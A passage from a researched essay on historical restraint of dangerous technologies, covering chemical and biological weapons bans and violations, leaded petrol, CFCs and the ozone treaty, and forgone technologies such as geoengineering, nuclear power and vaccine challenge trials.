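| Petrov, 1983 | Other people would have had to confirm the attack | Another officer might have reported it as real | Soviet launch procedures, and what other officers did in earlier false alarms |
| Able Archer, 1983 | No one has found a Soviet plan to attack that week | American officers held back without understanding the danger | Soviet General Staff and Politburo records for that November |

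Engineers can answer the question about Goldsboro better than historians can answer the others, because they can test a switch thousands of times. Jones did not think the one in the Goldsboro bomb was good enough. In an Arms Control Wonk (2019) post about another accident, the writer wonders whether luck alone can explain why so many mishaps have produced no nuclear explosion. In September 1980 a workman at a missile silo in Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy socket that punctured a fuel tank. The missile exploded and threw out its nine-megaton warhead, which did not go off. The record of accidents without a nuclear explosion is good evidence that the safety features had some strength. It is little evidence about a captain's judgement, because nobody at Damascus had to decide whether a war had begun.

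## Chemical and biological weapons

Most countries that have nuclear weapons have joined treaties that completely ban chemical and biological weapons, but none belongs to a treaty that forbids it to have nuclear weapons. Armies have used chemical and biological weapons in several wars and left them in storage in others, so historians can compare wars in which armies used them with wars in which they didn't. Nuclear weapons allow less comparison because they have been used in only one war.

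### Gas in the First World War

At The Hague in 1899, European powers agreed not to fire projectiles meant to spread asphyxiating gas, although no one yet had a gas shell that worked. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) describes how quickly this agreement failed. The report, published by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reviews attempts to limit weapons since antiquity.

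French troops threw tear gas grenades in August 1914, weeks after the war began, but the gas soon drifted away. Germany fired irritant shells at British troops that October and 18,000 tear gas shells at Russian positions in January 1915, also without effect. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers released 170 tons of chlorine from canisters, and the cloud killed or injured about 6,000 French troops. France and Britain protested, and Germany replied that the ban covered only projectiles. A few months later, Britain also released chlorine, at Loos, where the wind blew it back over British lines.

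In World War I, fear of enemy gas attacks made the use of gas more likely. Germany worried that France would use it first, and Scharre and Lamberth suggest that mistaken American newspaper reports of a French gas shell may have added to this fear. Both sides were also desperate to break the deadlock in the trenches, and nobody yet knew how well gas would work. Gas turned out to have little effect on the war's outcome. The armies fired 66 million gas shells, but gas caused only about 90,000 of the war's 17 million deaths, largely because soldiers soon had protective equipment.

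### The Second World War

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. Countries could still make and store them, and many joined on condition that they could use gas against an enemy who used it first. Deterrence therefore continued alongside the legal ban.

Italy and Japan both signed the 1925 Geneva Protocol, though only Italy had ratified it by the time they used gas on opponents who had none. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China.

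Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, according to Scharre and Lamberth, but none of them used gas in combat in Europe, apart from a few isolated incidents in Poland. Britain intended to use gas if Germany invaded, and the United States considered using it in an invasion of Japan. In July 1944, while German flying bombs were hitting London, Winston Churchill asked his military advisers for a cold-blooded calculation of whether gas attacks on Germany would benefit Britain, and told them it was absurd to consider morality. They advised against the attacks, partly because Germany would retaliate with gas.

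Germany also had nerve agents, which were far deadlier than any chemical weapon the Allies had. According to the usual account, the chemist Otto Ambros told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies probably had them too, but they did not. If the account is right, a mistaken belief that the Allies could retaliate with nerve agents helped to deter Germany.

The same German government was meanwhile using gas to commit genocide. It murdered about 2.7 million Jews at its killing centres, most of them with gas. Some writers think Hitler avoided gas on the battlefield because it had temporarily blinded him as a soldier in 1918, but any aversion he felt did not extend to people who couldn't fight back. Gas killed far more prisoners in the Second World War than it had killed soldiers in the First. The war therefore counts as a success for the ban only if one ignores the use of gas outside combat.

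### Iraq's war with Iran

Iraq had been a party to the Geneva Protocol since 1931, but it began using mustard gas against Iranian troops in 1983 and nerve agents in 1984. United Nations investigators repeatedly confirmed Iraq's use of chemical weapons. Scharre and Lamberth write that both sides used them extensively, but the evidence that Iran did is much weaker. The Security Council condemned the attacks but did not punish Iraq. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq, and killed an estimated 3,000 to 5,000 people.

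Gas helped Iraq break up attacks by Iranian infantry, many of whom had poor protection. Fear of gas attacks on Tehran may also have contributed to Iran's decision to accept a ceasefire in the summer of 1988.

Three years later, Iraq was losing a war against the American-led coalition and still had chemical weapons, but did not use them. A plausible reason is that Iraq feared American nuclear retaliation, even though President Bush had privately ruled it out. Coalition troops also had good protective equipment, so gas would have achieved less against them than against the Iranians.

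### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 goes much further than the protocol of 1925. Its members may not make, keep or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they have under inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). On 7 July 2023, in Kentucky, the United States destroyed the last chemical weapon that any member had declared (OPCW, 2023). Members had by then declared and destroyed 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents (OPCW, 2025). Eight countries, including the United States, Russia and India, have destroyed their declared chemical weapons, but only South Africa has given up nuclear weapons it built itself.

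Inspectors can watch a country destroy only the weapons they know about. Russia said it had finished destroying its stockpile in 2017. A few months later, Britain accused it of using a nerve agent to try to kill a former spy in Salisbury, an attack that led to the death of a local woman. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan have never become full members of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

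Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American bombing. That August, an attack with the nerve agent sarin on Ghouta, near Damascus, had killed hundreds of people, possibly more than 1,400, and the United States blamed President Bashar al-Assad's government. After Syria agreed to join, inspectors supervised the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But Assad's forces kept some sarin and also turned to chlorine, which has many civilian uses. The OPCW team that identifies attackers blamed the Syrian air force in each of its first three reports and the Islamic State group in its fourth. By March 2026 it had issued a fifth report, on an attack at Kafr Zeita (Ukraine, 2026).

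Assad gave up most of his chemical weapons stockpile when the United States threatened him, but he kept gassing people when he thought he would not be punished. This is poor evidence for restraint, although the Chemical Weapons Convention did leave him with much less sarin.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use tear gas but bars armies from using it as a method of warfare. This seems perverse, since tear gas rarely kills. One argument for the rule is that "no gas" is easy to understand and check, whereas a ban with exceptions may gradually break down. Gas warfare in the First World War began with tear gas and escalated to lethal gases.

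In November 2024, the OPCW first confirmed CS, a common tear gas, in samples from a Ukrainian trench. According to The Moscow Times' *Chemical weapons watchdog says banned gas found in Ukraine samples* (2024), it did not try to establish where the gas had come from. For its second report, the OPCW had two laboratories independently test nine samples from three incidents in October 2024. Both found CS or its traces on the grenades and in the soil and plants around them. OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit on the Activities Carried Out* (2025) covers a further incident, near the village of Mariivka in February 2025.

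The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russia further intensifies its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine* (2025) reports that Dutch and German intelligence agencies concluded that Russian troops in Ukraine were using tear gas and chloropicrin, a more dangerous choking agent, as standard practice, with their commanders' support. By then Ukraine had counted more than 9,000 chemical attacks but attributed only three deaths directly to the chemicals. Most of the harm came when gas drove soldiers out of their shelters and conventional weapons killed them in the open.

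In November 2026 a Ukrainian investigation, with help from the OPCW, linked one tear-gas attack to Russian forces. *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) reports that investigators relied partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel, which they say shows a drone dropping a gas grenade in September 2024. According to *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026), Russia's envoy called the Telegram post a fabrication, while the OPCW said that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards. Ukraine had by then counted more than 14,000 incidents, 3,000 of which left soldiers needing medical care. Thirty-four countries and the European Union appealed to the OPCW to identify those responsible, according to *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (The Straits Times).

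The laboratory results are strong evidence that someone used tear gas on the front line. The evidence that Russia did so comes from Ukraine and two countries that support it, but it is consistent and detailed. The total of 14,000 is Ukraine's own count, and nobody has checked most of it. If even a small part of it is right, a member of the convention has been routinely violating it for years.

### A taboo, or a weapon of little use?

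| Who had gas | Opponent | Could the opponent reply in kind? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Britain and France, 1915–18 | Each other | Yes, within months | Mass use |
| Italy, 1935–36 | Ethiopia | No | Use |
| Japan, 1937–45 | China | No | Use |
| Germany and the Allies, 1939–45 | Each other | Yes | Almost no use in battle |
| United States, 1950–53 | China and North Korea | Hardly | No use |
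| Egypt, 1960s | Rebels in Yemen | No | Use |
| Iraq, 1983–88 | Iran and the Kurds | Hardly | Mass use |
| Iraq, 1991 | American-led coalition | Yes, and with nuclear weapons | No use |
| Syria, from 2012 | Rebels and civilians | No | Repeated use |

After 1918, every government in the table that used gas did so against people who couldn't retaliate with gas, as Waltz's theory of deterrence would predict. But the table makes restraint look rarer than it was, because it omits most of the wars in which a government had gas and did not use it against a weaker opponent. It omits the American war in Korea, for example.

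The political scientist Richard Price thinks a taboo explains much of this restraint. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), he argues that cruelty alone can't explain why gas was treated differently, because shells and fire also kill people slowly and painfully. People also condemned firearms and submarines as cruel when they were new, but accepted them once militaries had adopted them. Price traces the taboo to the Hague agreement, which put gas in a category of its own before any army depended on it, and to the association of gas with poison, long thought a dishonourable weapon. In the 1920s, hoping to win money for their programmes, American supporters of chemical weapons exaggerated what gas could do to cities, which frightened the public and strengthened the case for a ban. After armies had fought the Second World War without using gas, people found it easier to believe that civilised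 countries did not use it. Price does not think this was entirely to their credit, since the same idea of civilisation had made it easier for Italy to gas Ethiopians.

Scharre and Lamberth put more weight on military usefulness. They think the main difference between the two world wars was that by 1939 everyone knew gas would not decide a battle. British planners expected explosives to work better than gas against German troops landing on the beaches. If using gas would only provoke gas attacks in return, neither side had much reason to start. But Scharre and Lamberth also say that far more countries would use gas if its military value were all that mattered, because even the threat of it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks.

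Lack of usefulness explains the restraint on gas in Europe well, but less so in the Pacific. By 1945 Japan had little ability to retaliate against the United States, and its soldiers were fighting from caves and tunnels where gas would have been effective. American planners proposed using gas on the island of Iwo Jima, and by several accounts President Franklin Roosevelt, who hated the weapon, refused. Nearly 7,000 Americans died taking the island. Japan could still have used gas in China in response, so deterrence may have played some part, but this is one of the best cases of a leader giving up a useful weapon because he thought it was wrong. The restraint also depended on Roosevelt himself, and the army considered gas again after his death.

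The political scientist Jeffrey Legro argued in *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995) that most officers disliked gas and had built their armies around other weapons, so they had trained little with it and were not ready to use it. Gas was less useful to them partly because they had never wanted it, which also makes the two explanations hard to separate. Tannenwald made a similar argument about the bomb in Korea.

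Violators' behavior gives some support to Price's view. Assad denied using gas, and Russia denies it too. They would have no reason to lie if they expected nobody to care. But the lies also show that the taboo does little to protect people whose attackers expect only criticism.

### Germs in Japan and the United States

Germ weapons test the link between survival and restraint more directly than gas, because an infectious disease can spread to the people who released it. During Japan's war in China, an army organisation called Unit 731, led by the doctor Shiro Ishii, killed some 3,000 prisoners in experiments and spread plague, cholera and other diseases among Chinese civilians. Estimates of the total deaths range from thousands to several hundred thousand. In 1942 Japanese troops advanced into an area that their own side had contaminated. The historian Sheldon Harris cites a captured soldier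 who said that more than 1,700 of them died. American officials later protected Ishii from prosecution in return for his data.

The United States had biological weapons from the 1940s until President Nixon renounced them in November 1969. In *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), Jonathan Tucker attributes the decision mostly to practical considerations. Nixon's advisers thought germ weapons were unpredictable and added little to the nuclear arsenal, and they feared that American research would help poorer countries get a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Nixon also wanted to answer criticism of American tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. His speechwriter William Safire remembered him saying that the country would never use germs and would respond to a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

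Some military tests had suggested that biological weapons could kill people over very large areas. Nixon gave up a weapon that might have worked, but he still had nuclear weapons, which were more powerful. His decision was real restraint, but we can infer little from it about what a country without nuclear weapons would do.

### The Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, along with the United States and Britain. Within about two years of signing, it had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, to expand its secret biological weapons programme. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites, working on anthrax, plague, smallpox and Marburg virus, a relative of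 Ebola.

On 2 April 1979 a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and the secret police confiscated hospital records, but two pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid tissue samples and notes. The American biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier found the meat story plausible, led a team to the city after the Soviet Union collapsed. By interviewing families, the team worked out where the victims had been on 2 April. Most had been in a narrow strip running downwind from the laboratory, and farm animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible, and Meselson and his colleagues published a map of their findings in *Science* in 1994.

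Soviet officials concealed their biological weapons programme from foreign governments for more than fifteen years. Biopreparat, the agency that ran much of it, also did genuine medical research, and many of its staff knew only their own part of the work. The United States suspected a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention after the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk but couldn't prove it. The programme came to light mainly because insiders left the country. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. When American and British experts visited some of the sites in 1991, their hosts still denied that the programme existed.

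Many Soviet officials seem to have believed that the American renunciation of biological weapons was a trick. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that American intelligence encouraged this belief by feeding the Soviets false reports of a secret programme. If he is right, those reports helped provoke the arms race that the United States was trying to end.

The Soviet smallpox program is the most serious evidence outside nuclear history against the claim that people reliably restrain technologies that could destroy them. By Alibek's account, the Soviet Union stored tons of smallpox virus for use in a war with the United States, although it had proposed the worldwide campaign that eradicated the disease by 1980. Smallpox kills about three in ten of the unvaccinated people it infects, and countries were giving up routine vaccination. The Soviet government could have vaccinated its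 own citizens, so LeCun's point about the difficulty of protecting them would not have applied, but an escaped virus would still have spread through neutral countries. The Soviet Union built these weapons but did not use them, so its restraint extended only to their use.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Soviet leaders at least wanted their country to survive. Shoko Asahara, who led Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group with thousands of members, taught that a world war would soon end civilisation and that his followers would survive to build a new one. He eventually wanted to hasten the war, and he told his followers that killing people could save the victims' souls. The group included trained scientists and had a great deal of money.

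Between 1990 and 1993 Aum tried several times to attack people in and around Tokyo with anthrax and botulinum toxin. As far as anyone knows, these attacks harmed nobody. The group then turned to sarin, which killed eight people in Matsumoto in June 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. Thousands more sought medical help.

Neither law nor morality restrained Aum, and deterrence would have done little against people who welcomed a war. Police were also slow to investigate a religious organisation. The group's lack of skill did more to protect the public. Richard Danzig and his colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 CNAS study, found that Aum made basic mistakes with its biological weapons and was better at chemistry. Bostrom worries about similarly unrestrained groups in his "easy nukes" scenario, but Aum's weapons were difficult enough to make that the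 damage was limited.

Aum's motives were mixed, however. Its leaders knew that police were about to raid their buildings, and they seem to have attacked the subway to disrupt the investigation and save their organisation, which is a much more ordinary reason for violence. The attack did not delay the police for long, and Japan executed Asahara and twelve of his followers in 2018.

### When bans hold

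The legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof have each compared past attempts to restrict weapons, and Scharre and Lamberth summarise both. Watts lists six factors: how effective a weapon is, how new it is, how widely armies have deployed it, whether ordinary military medicine can treat the wounds, how much it disrupts the balance of power, and how notorious it is. Crootof lists eight that affect whether an outright ban succeeds: needless suffering, indiscriminate effects, military usefulness, whether anything else could do the same job, a clear and narrow rule, earlier bans, public campaigns, and how many countries join and which ones. Both think the weapon's effectiveness matters most.

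Scharre and Lamberth group these factors by whether governments want a ban and whether they can make it work. Governments' desire for a ban depends on how useful and how horrible they think the weapon is. Their ability to make it work depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armies are able to obey it, whether others can see violations, and how many countries have to cooperate. Scharre and Lamberth find that a treaty's legal status makes little or no difference. They think that fear of retaliation restrains armies in wartime more than world opinion does.

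The Second World War is a good test because governments that observed the ban on gassing each other's soldiers still bombed each other's cities, although the Hague conference of 1907 had forbidden attacks on undefended towns.

| Factor | Gas in battle: the ban held in Europe | Bombing of cities: the ban failed |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low against soldiers with masks | High, or so air commanders believed |
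| Horror | Widely thought worse than other ways of dying | Terrible, but similar to shelling |
| Clarity | "No gas" | Governments could argue about whether a town was undefended |
| Ability to obey | Easy | Difficult, because bombers often missed their targets |
| Visible violations | Yes | Yes, but an accident looked like a deliberate attack |
| Earlier rules | Very old customs against poison | A temporary ban on dropping projectiles from balloons |

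Hitler at first avoided bombing British cities because he expected Britain to reply in kind. Then German aircraft hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Germany in return, and the restraint collapsed. Fear of retaliation had supported the bans on both city bombing and chemical weapons. An accident was enough to set off retaliation in the case of bombing, and the same fear then gave each side a reason to hit back harder.

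These factors fit the two cases well, but the researchers chose them knowing how the cases had turned out. Watts and Crootof list 14 factors between them, some overlapping, and a list that long can explain almost any result afterwards. Some of the successes also required governments to give up little. Governments have kept their promise not to use lasers designed to blind people permanently, but they are still allowed to use lasers that dazzle soldiers temporarily, which serve much the same purpose.

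The Biological Weapons Convention is a harder test for the list. The ban was clear and complete, the weapons had a terrible reputation, and the American government thought they had little military use, yet the Soviet Union violated the treaty on an enormous scale. Scharre and Lamberth count it among the most successful bans ever, which is fair if success means that countries rarely use the weapons, but if it means that countries don't build them, the ban was a failure in the 1980s.

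Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, blame the lack of inspections under the biological convention. The OPCW can send inspectors to its members, while members of the biological convention rely mainly on each other's assurances. The United States later rejected a proposed inspection system, partly to protect its companies' commercial secrets. Syria shows that inspections don't prevent every violation. But they might have made the Soviet programme harder to hide, since a laboratory network with tens of thousands of staff is hard to conceal from inspectors who can choose where to look. Inspectors could much more easily miss a group the size of Aum.

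## Civilian technologies that did harm and technologies held back

People make poison gas and nuclear weapons to kill, so their danger is known from the start. Most harmful technologies, however, are ordinary products that do their damage as a side effect. The American engineer Thomas Midgley helped to invent two of the worst while working for General Motors. In 1921 his laboratory found that a lead compound improved petrol, and in 1928 he led the work on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that turned out to destroy the ozone layer. It took about a century to get lead out of petrol, but governments agreed to limit CFCs 13 years after chemists first warned about them.

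### Leaded petrol

Engines of the early 1920s suffered from "knocking", an uneven burning of the fuel that wasted power and could damage the engine. On 9 December 1921, Midgley's laboratory found that adding two to four grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of petrol prevented knocking. A penny's worth would treat a gallon, according to *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005), a history based largely on company and government archives.

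Lead was already one of the best-known industrial poisons. Within about a year, scientists at Harvard, Yale and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had warned GM. A chemist who had worked on tetraethyl lead for years called it "a creeping and malicious poison". When the US Public Health Service asked about the danger, Midgley replied that the company had considered it very seriously but had no experimental data. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923 anyway. The next month Midgley calculated that leaded petrol could take a fifth of the market and earn about $36 million a year.

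The additive killed some of the workers who made it before anyone could measure its harm to the public. In October 1924, workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent. Seven died there, ten at a DuPont plant, and at least two in Dayton, Ohio, where GM had its laboratory. Midgley poured the liquid over his hands in front of reporters and blamed the workers for ignoring instructions. *Can we ever get the lead out?* (Jones, 2021) reports that he had himself needed a long recovery from lead poisoning. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales.

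The Public Health Service held a conference on leaded gasoline in Washington on 20 May 1925. By then GM, DuPont and Standard Oil were selling the lead additive through a joint company, Ethyl, and they argued that nothing else could reduce engine knocking, which they knew was untrue. Midgley had written in 1922 that alcohol and benzene reduced knocking, and Standard Oil was selling a benzene blend in Baltimore and Washington. About two dozen other industrial countries routinely used alcohol. Several people had expected to present alternatives, but discussion of them was ruled out at the last minute, and the conference closed after one day.

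A committee of six medical experts then had a few months to assess the risk of leaded gasoline. It relied on a test by Ethyl in which most of the lead seemed to stay in the engine, and in January 1926 it found "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that years of widespread use might prove more dangerous, and said the research must continue. For the next forty years, most of that research came from Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, who taught that lead was harmless below a certain level in the blood.

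Jones is kinder to Midgley than most writers are. He thinks Midgley investigated the hazard with the tools of his day and honestly expected the lead to be too dilute to matter. American petrol consumption later grew about tenfold, which would have been hard to foresee in 1923. That growth may excuse a poor estimate of the dose, but not telling a public inquiry that there were no alternatives.

Kehoe's position began to collapse in 1965, when the geochemist Clair Patterson reported that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about a thousand times its natural amount of lead. Patterson lost research funding and nearly lost his job. Health concerns were only part of the reason lead was removed from American petrol. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required large cuts in other exhaust gases. GM had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962 and wanted to make these cuts with catalytic converters, which leaded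 petrol ruins. American limits on lead took effect from 1975, and Ethyl fought them in court. Kovarik reports that the average lead level in young children's blood fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996.

Other countries followed at very different speeds. In 1996 the World Bank estimated that switching would save more than ten times its cost in health care, but Algeria did not use up its last leaded petrol for cars until August 2021. Small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

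Michael McFarland and two colleagues estimated in 2022 that lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 points each on average. The United Nations has said that ending the use of leaded petrol in road vehicles prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year worldwide, but this is a rough extrapolation. Leaded petrol never threatened to end humanity, and the harm its sellers suffered themselves was tiny compared with their profits, so it fits the external-cost model well. Its history is strong evidence against the idea that people stop selling a product once they know it is poisonous.

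### CFCs and the ozone layer

CFCs began as a safety improvement. Refrigerators of the 1920s used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which sometimes leaked and killed people. CFCs did not catch fire or poison anyone. Midgley demonstrated this to fellow chemists in 1930 by inhaling some and blowing out a candle. Manufacturers later used CFCs in air conditioners, foam and spray cans.

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained in *Nature* why the stability of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) was dangerous. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules, because it comes out of the reaction unchanged and can react with another. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and cataracts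 and damage crops. The World Meteorological Organization issued its first global statement on the risk in 1975 (WMO 2025).

DuPont, the largest producer, replied that the theory was unproven. In newspaper advertisements in 1975, it promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. Many Americans stopped buying the spray cans without waiting for proof, and the United States banned CFCs in most of them in 1978. But other uses of CFCs kept growing, and by the early 1980s DuPont had cut back its research into substitutes, which would have cost more than CFCs and attracted few customers without regulation.

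In May 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this. DuPont publicly backed international limits in 1986. On 16 September 1987, before scientists had confirmed that CFCs were causing the ozone loss, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

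In March 1988, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts in CFCs. Less than three weeks later, after a panel organised by NASA reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too, the company announced it would stop making them. Governments strengthened the Montreal Protocol several times. Industrial countries ended almost all CFC production by 1996, and developing countries did so by 2010, with help from a fund that paid for the change.

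In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated what would have happened if CFC production had grown by 3 percent a year. By 2065, the world would have lost 67 percent of its 1980 ozone, and the radiation that causes sunburn would have more than doubled in northern summers. In 2021, a team led by Paul Young added the damage to plants, which would have absorbed less carbon and so warmed the planet by another 0.5 to 1 degree by the end of this century. Both studies assume that nobody reacts for decades. But American consumers and regulators had already reacted in the 1970s, when ozone depletion was still a theory, so the outcome without the Montreal Protocol would probably have been bad but less extreme.

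People were also lucky with the chemistry. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, Paul Crutzen pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. If industry had based its products on bromine instead of chlorine, he thought, an ozone hole might have covered the whole world in every season by the 1970s, probably before anyone knew enough to explain it.

The ban has had one serious known violation. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and his colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, which is used to make foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11. In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace a large part of the increase to two provinces in eastern China. China tightened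 enforcement, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. Violations of this treaty leave traces in air that anyone can sample, an advantage the Biological Weapons Convention lacks.

WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the last full assessment, from 2022, which found that if policies stay in place, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*. The size of the hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. WMO (2025) attributes the small ozone loss of 2024 partly to natural variation, but credits international action for the longer improvement.

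### Why lead took so much longer

Comparing a century for lead with 13 years for CFCs exaggerates the difference. The table counts both periods from the first scientific warnings, but the century runs until the last country stopped, while the 13 years run only until a treaty.

| Stage | Leaded petrol, warnings in 1922 | CFCs, warning in 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting national limits begin in the United States | 1975, after 53 years | 1978, after 4 years |
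| The United States ends the main use | 1996, after 74 years | 1996, after 22 years |
| The last countries end the main use | 2021, after 99 years | 2010, after 36 years |

Lead still took much longer than CFCs at every stage, partly because the companies that sold it dominated the research. DuPont could argue with Molina and Rowland, but it could not control university chemists, NASA and the British Antarctic Survey. Lead's harm was also harder to detect, because it took a few IQ points from each of many children and researchers needed careful statistics to find the loss. The ozone hole, by contrast, was sudden, easy to show on a map and linked to cancer.

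The companies' interests differed too. Almost anyone could make alcohol or benzene, so Ethyl's owners would have lost a very profitable business to competitors if these had replaced lead. DuPont had the skills to make the more complicated chemicals that would replace CFCs, and a worldwide ban would force customers to buy them. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, since DuPont did not have a full range of substitutes ready in 1986 and had reason to fear lawsuits and stricter American rules. But in both cases control became much easier once a powerful company stood to gain from it or no longer stood to lose. GM turned against lead only after it had sold Ethyl and needed petrol that would not ruin its catalytic converters.

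The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that did not join and paid poorer members to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals. No comparable treaty existed for leaded petrol, perhaps because most of the harm stayed near the cars. Each government could have protected its own children without waiting for other countries, but many took decades to do so.

### Technologies that people could have used

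The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases in which people might have expected to gain a lot from a technology but did not pursue it because of downsides that would not directly affect them. This definition excludes people who held back to save their own lives, the motive that optimists about human survival mostly rely on. The cases can therefore show whether ethics and concern for strangers restrain people, but not whether fear of death does.

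AI Impacts' researchers find cases by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, then choose a "promising" one to investigate. Jeffrey Heninger had completed three investigations by March 2023. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists about a dozen more cases that the group had not yet investigated, including CFCs, airships and the genetic engineering of humans.

Heninger's first case is geoengineering, specifically cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Climate scientists long avoided publishing on the subject. After Crutzen broke this taboo with an essay in 2006, the number of papers rose from one or two a year to more than 50 in 2009. Researchers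 planned two outdoor experiments between 2010 and 2023, but neither took place, partly because environmental groups opposed them. Governments won't deploy the method until it has been tested, and opponents can argue against testing it on the grounds that nobody has shown it to be safe.

This restraint has weakened. In April 2022, a start-up called Make Sunsets began releasing balloons filled with sulphur dioxide over Mexico, as Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* describes. The amounts were far too small to affect the climate, but nobody had stopped the company. In 2025, a British government agency agreed to fund small outdoor experiments.

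People also disagree about whether it was wrong to hold back geoengineering. Heninger thinks it is much less risky than letting climate change continue. Many climate scientists are less sure, partly because rainfall might shift and partly because temperatures would rise quickly if a war or a change of government interrupted the spraying.

His second case is nuclear power, which some countries have embraced and others have rejected. France uses it to generate about 70 percent of its electricity. Italians voted against it in 1987, after the Chernobyl accident, and again in 2011, after Fukushima. The United States never banned it, but reactors begun there in the late 1970s cost about nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, largely because safety rules became stricter and changed often. AI Impacts estimates that if the country moved a fifth of its electricity from coal to nuclear power,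 about 20,000 fewer people would die from air pollution each year. Replacing natural gas instead would save about 2,000 lives a year. Gas has already replaced much of America's coal, so the lower figure is now more realistic.

The evidence from Germany is better because economists have studied an actual decision, the government's choice to close its reactors after Fukushima. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that shutting about half of them caused some 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because fossil fuels replaced part of the electricity. The closures saved about $0.2 billion a year in waste and accident risk and added $1.6 billion in operating costs. Accidents seem to have discouraged nuclear power in other countries too. CNAS (2025) reports that countries were more than 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before, although cheap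 fossil fuels in the late 1980s also made new plants less attractive. Demand for electricity may now be reversing the trend. Technology firms that need power for data centres are among the main backers of an American revival, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025).

The third case is human challenge trials, in which researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them. In an ordinary trial, researchers have to wait for enough people to catch the disease by chance. AI Impacts (2023) estimates that challenge trials could have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by two months, or more speculatively by six, and saved hundreds of thousands of lives or even millions. About 38,000 people offered to take part. Only one trial went ahead, and by then regulators had approved several vaccines.

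Heninger mainly blames the incentives of the review boards that must approve medical research. A board gets little credit when a study succeeds and a lot of blame when one goes wrong, so it tends to be cautious. Modern challenge trials have been fairly safe. Abo, Jamrozik and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic and scientific contributions of human challenge trials for vaccine development*, cite a review of 187 studies with over 10,000 participants, of whom 23 had serious complications and none died or suffered permanent harm.

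The estimate of lives lost is too confident, though. Before a challenge trial, researchers have to grow the virus to medical standards and find a safe dose, which Heninger himself says takes at least eight months. A team that started in March 2020 would have been ready in November at the earliest, when Pfizer and Moderna announced results from their ordinary trials. The two-month gain depends on finishing these preparations by July. Abo and colleagues note that ordinary trials went unusually fast because the virus was spreading widely and eligible volunteers were plentiful. Challenge trials may be more useful against rarer diseases.

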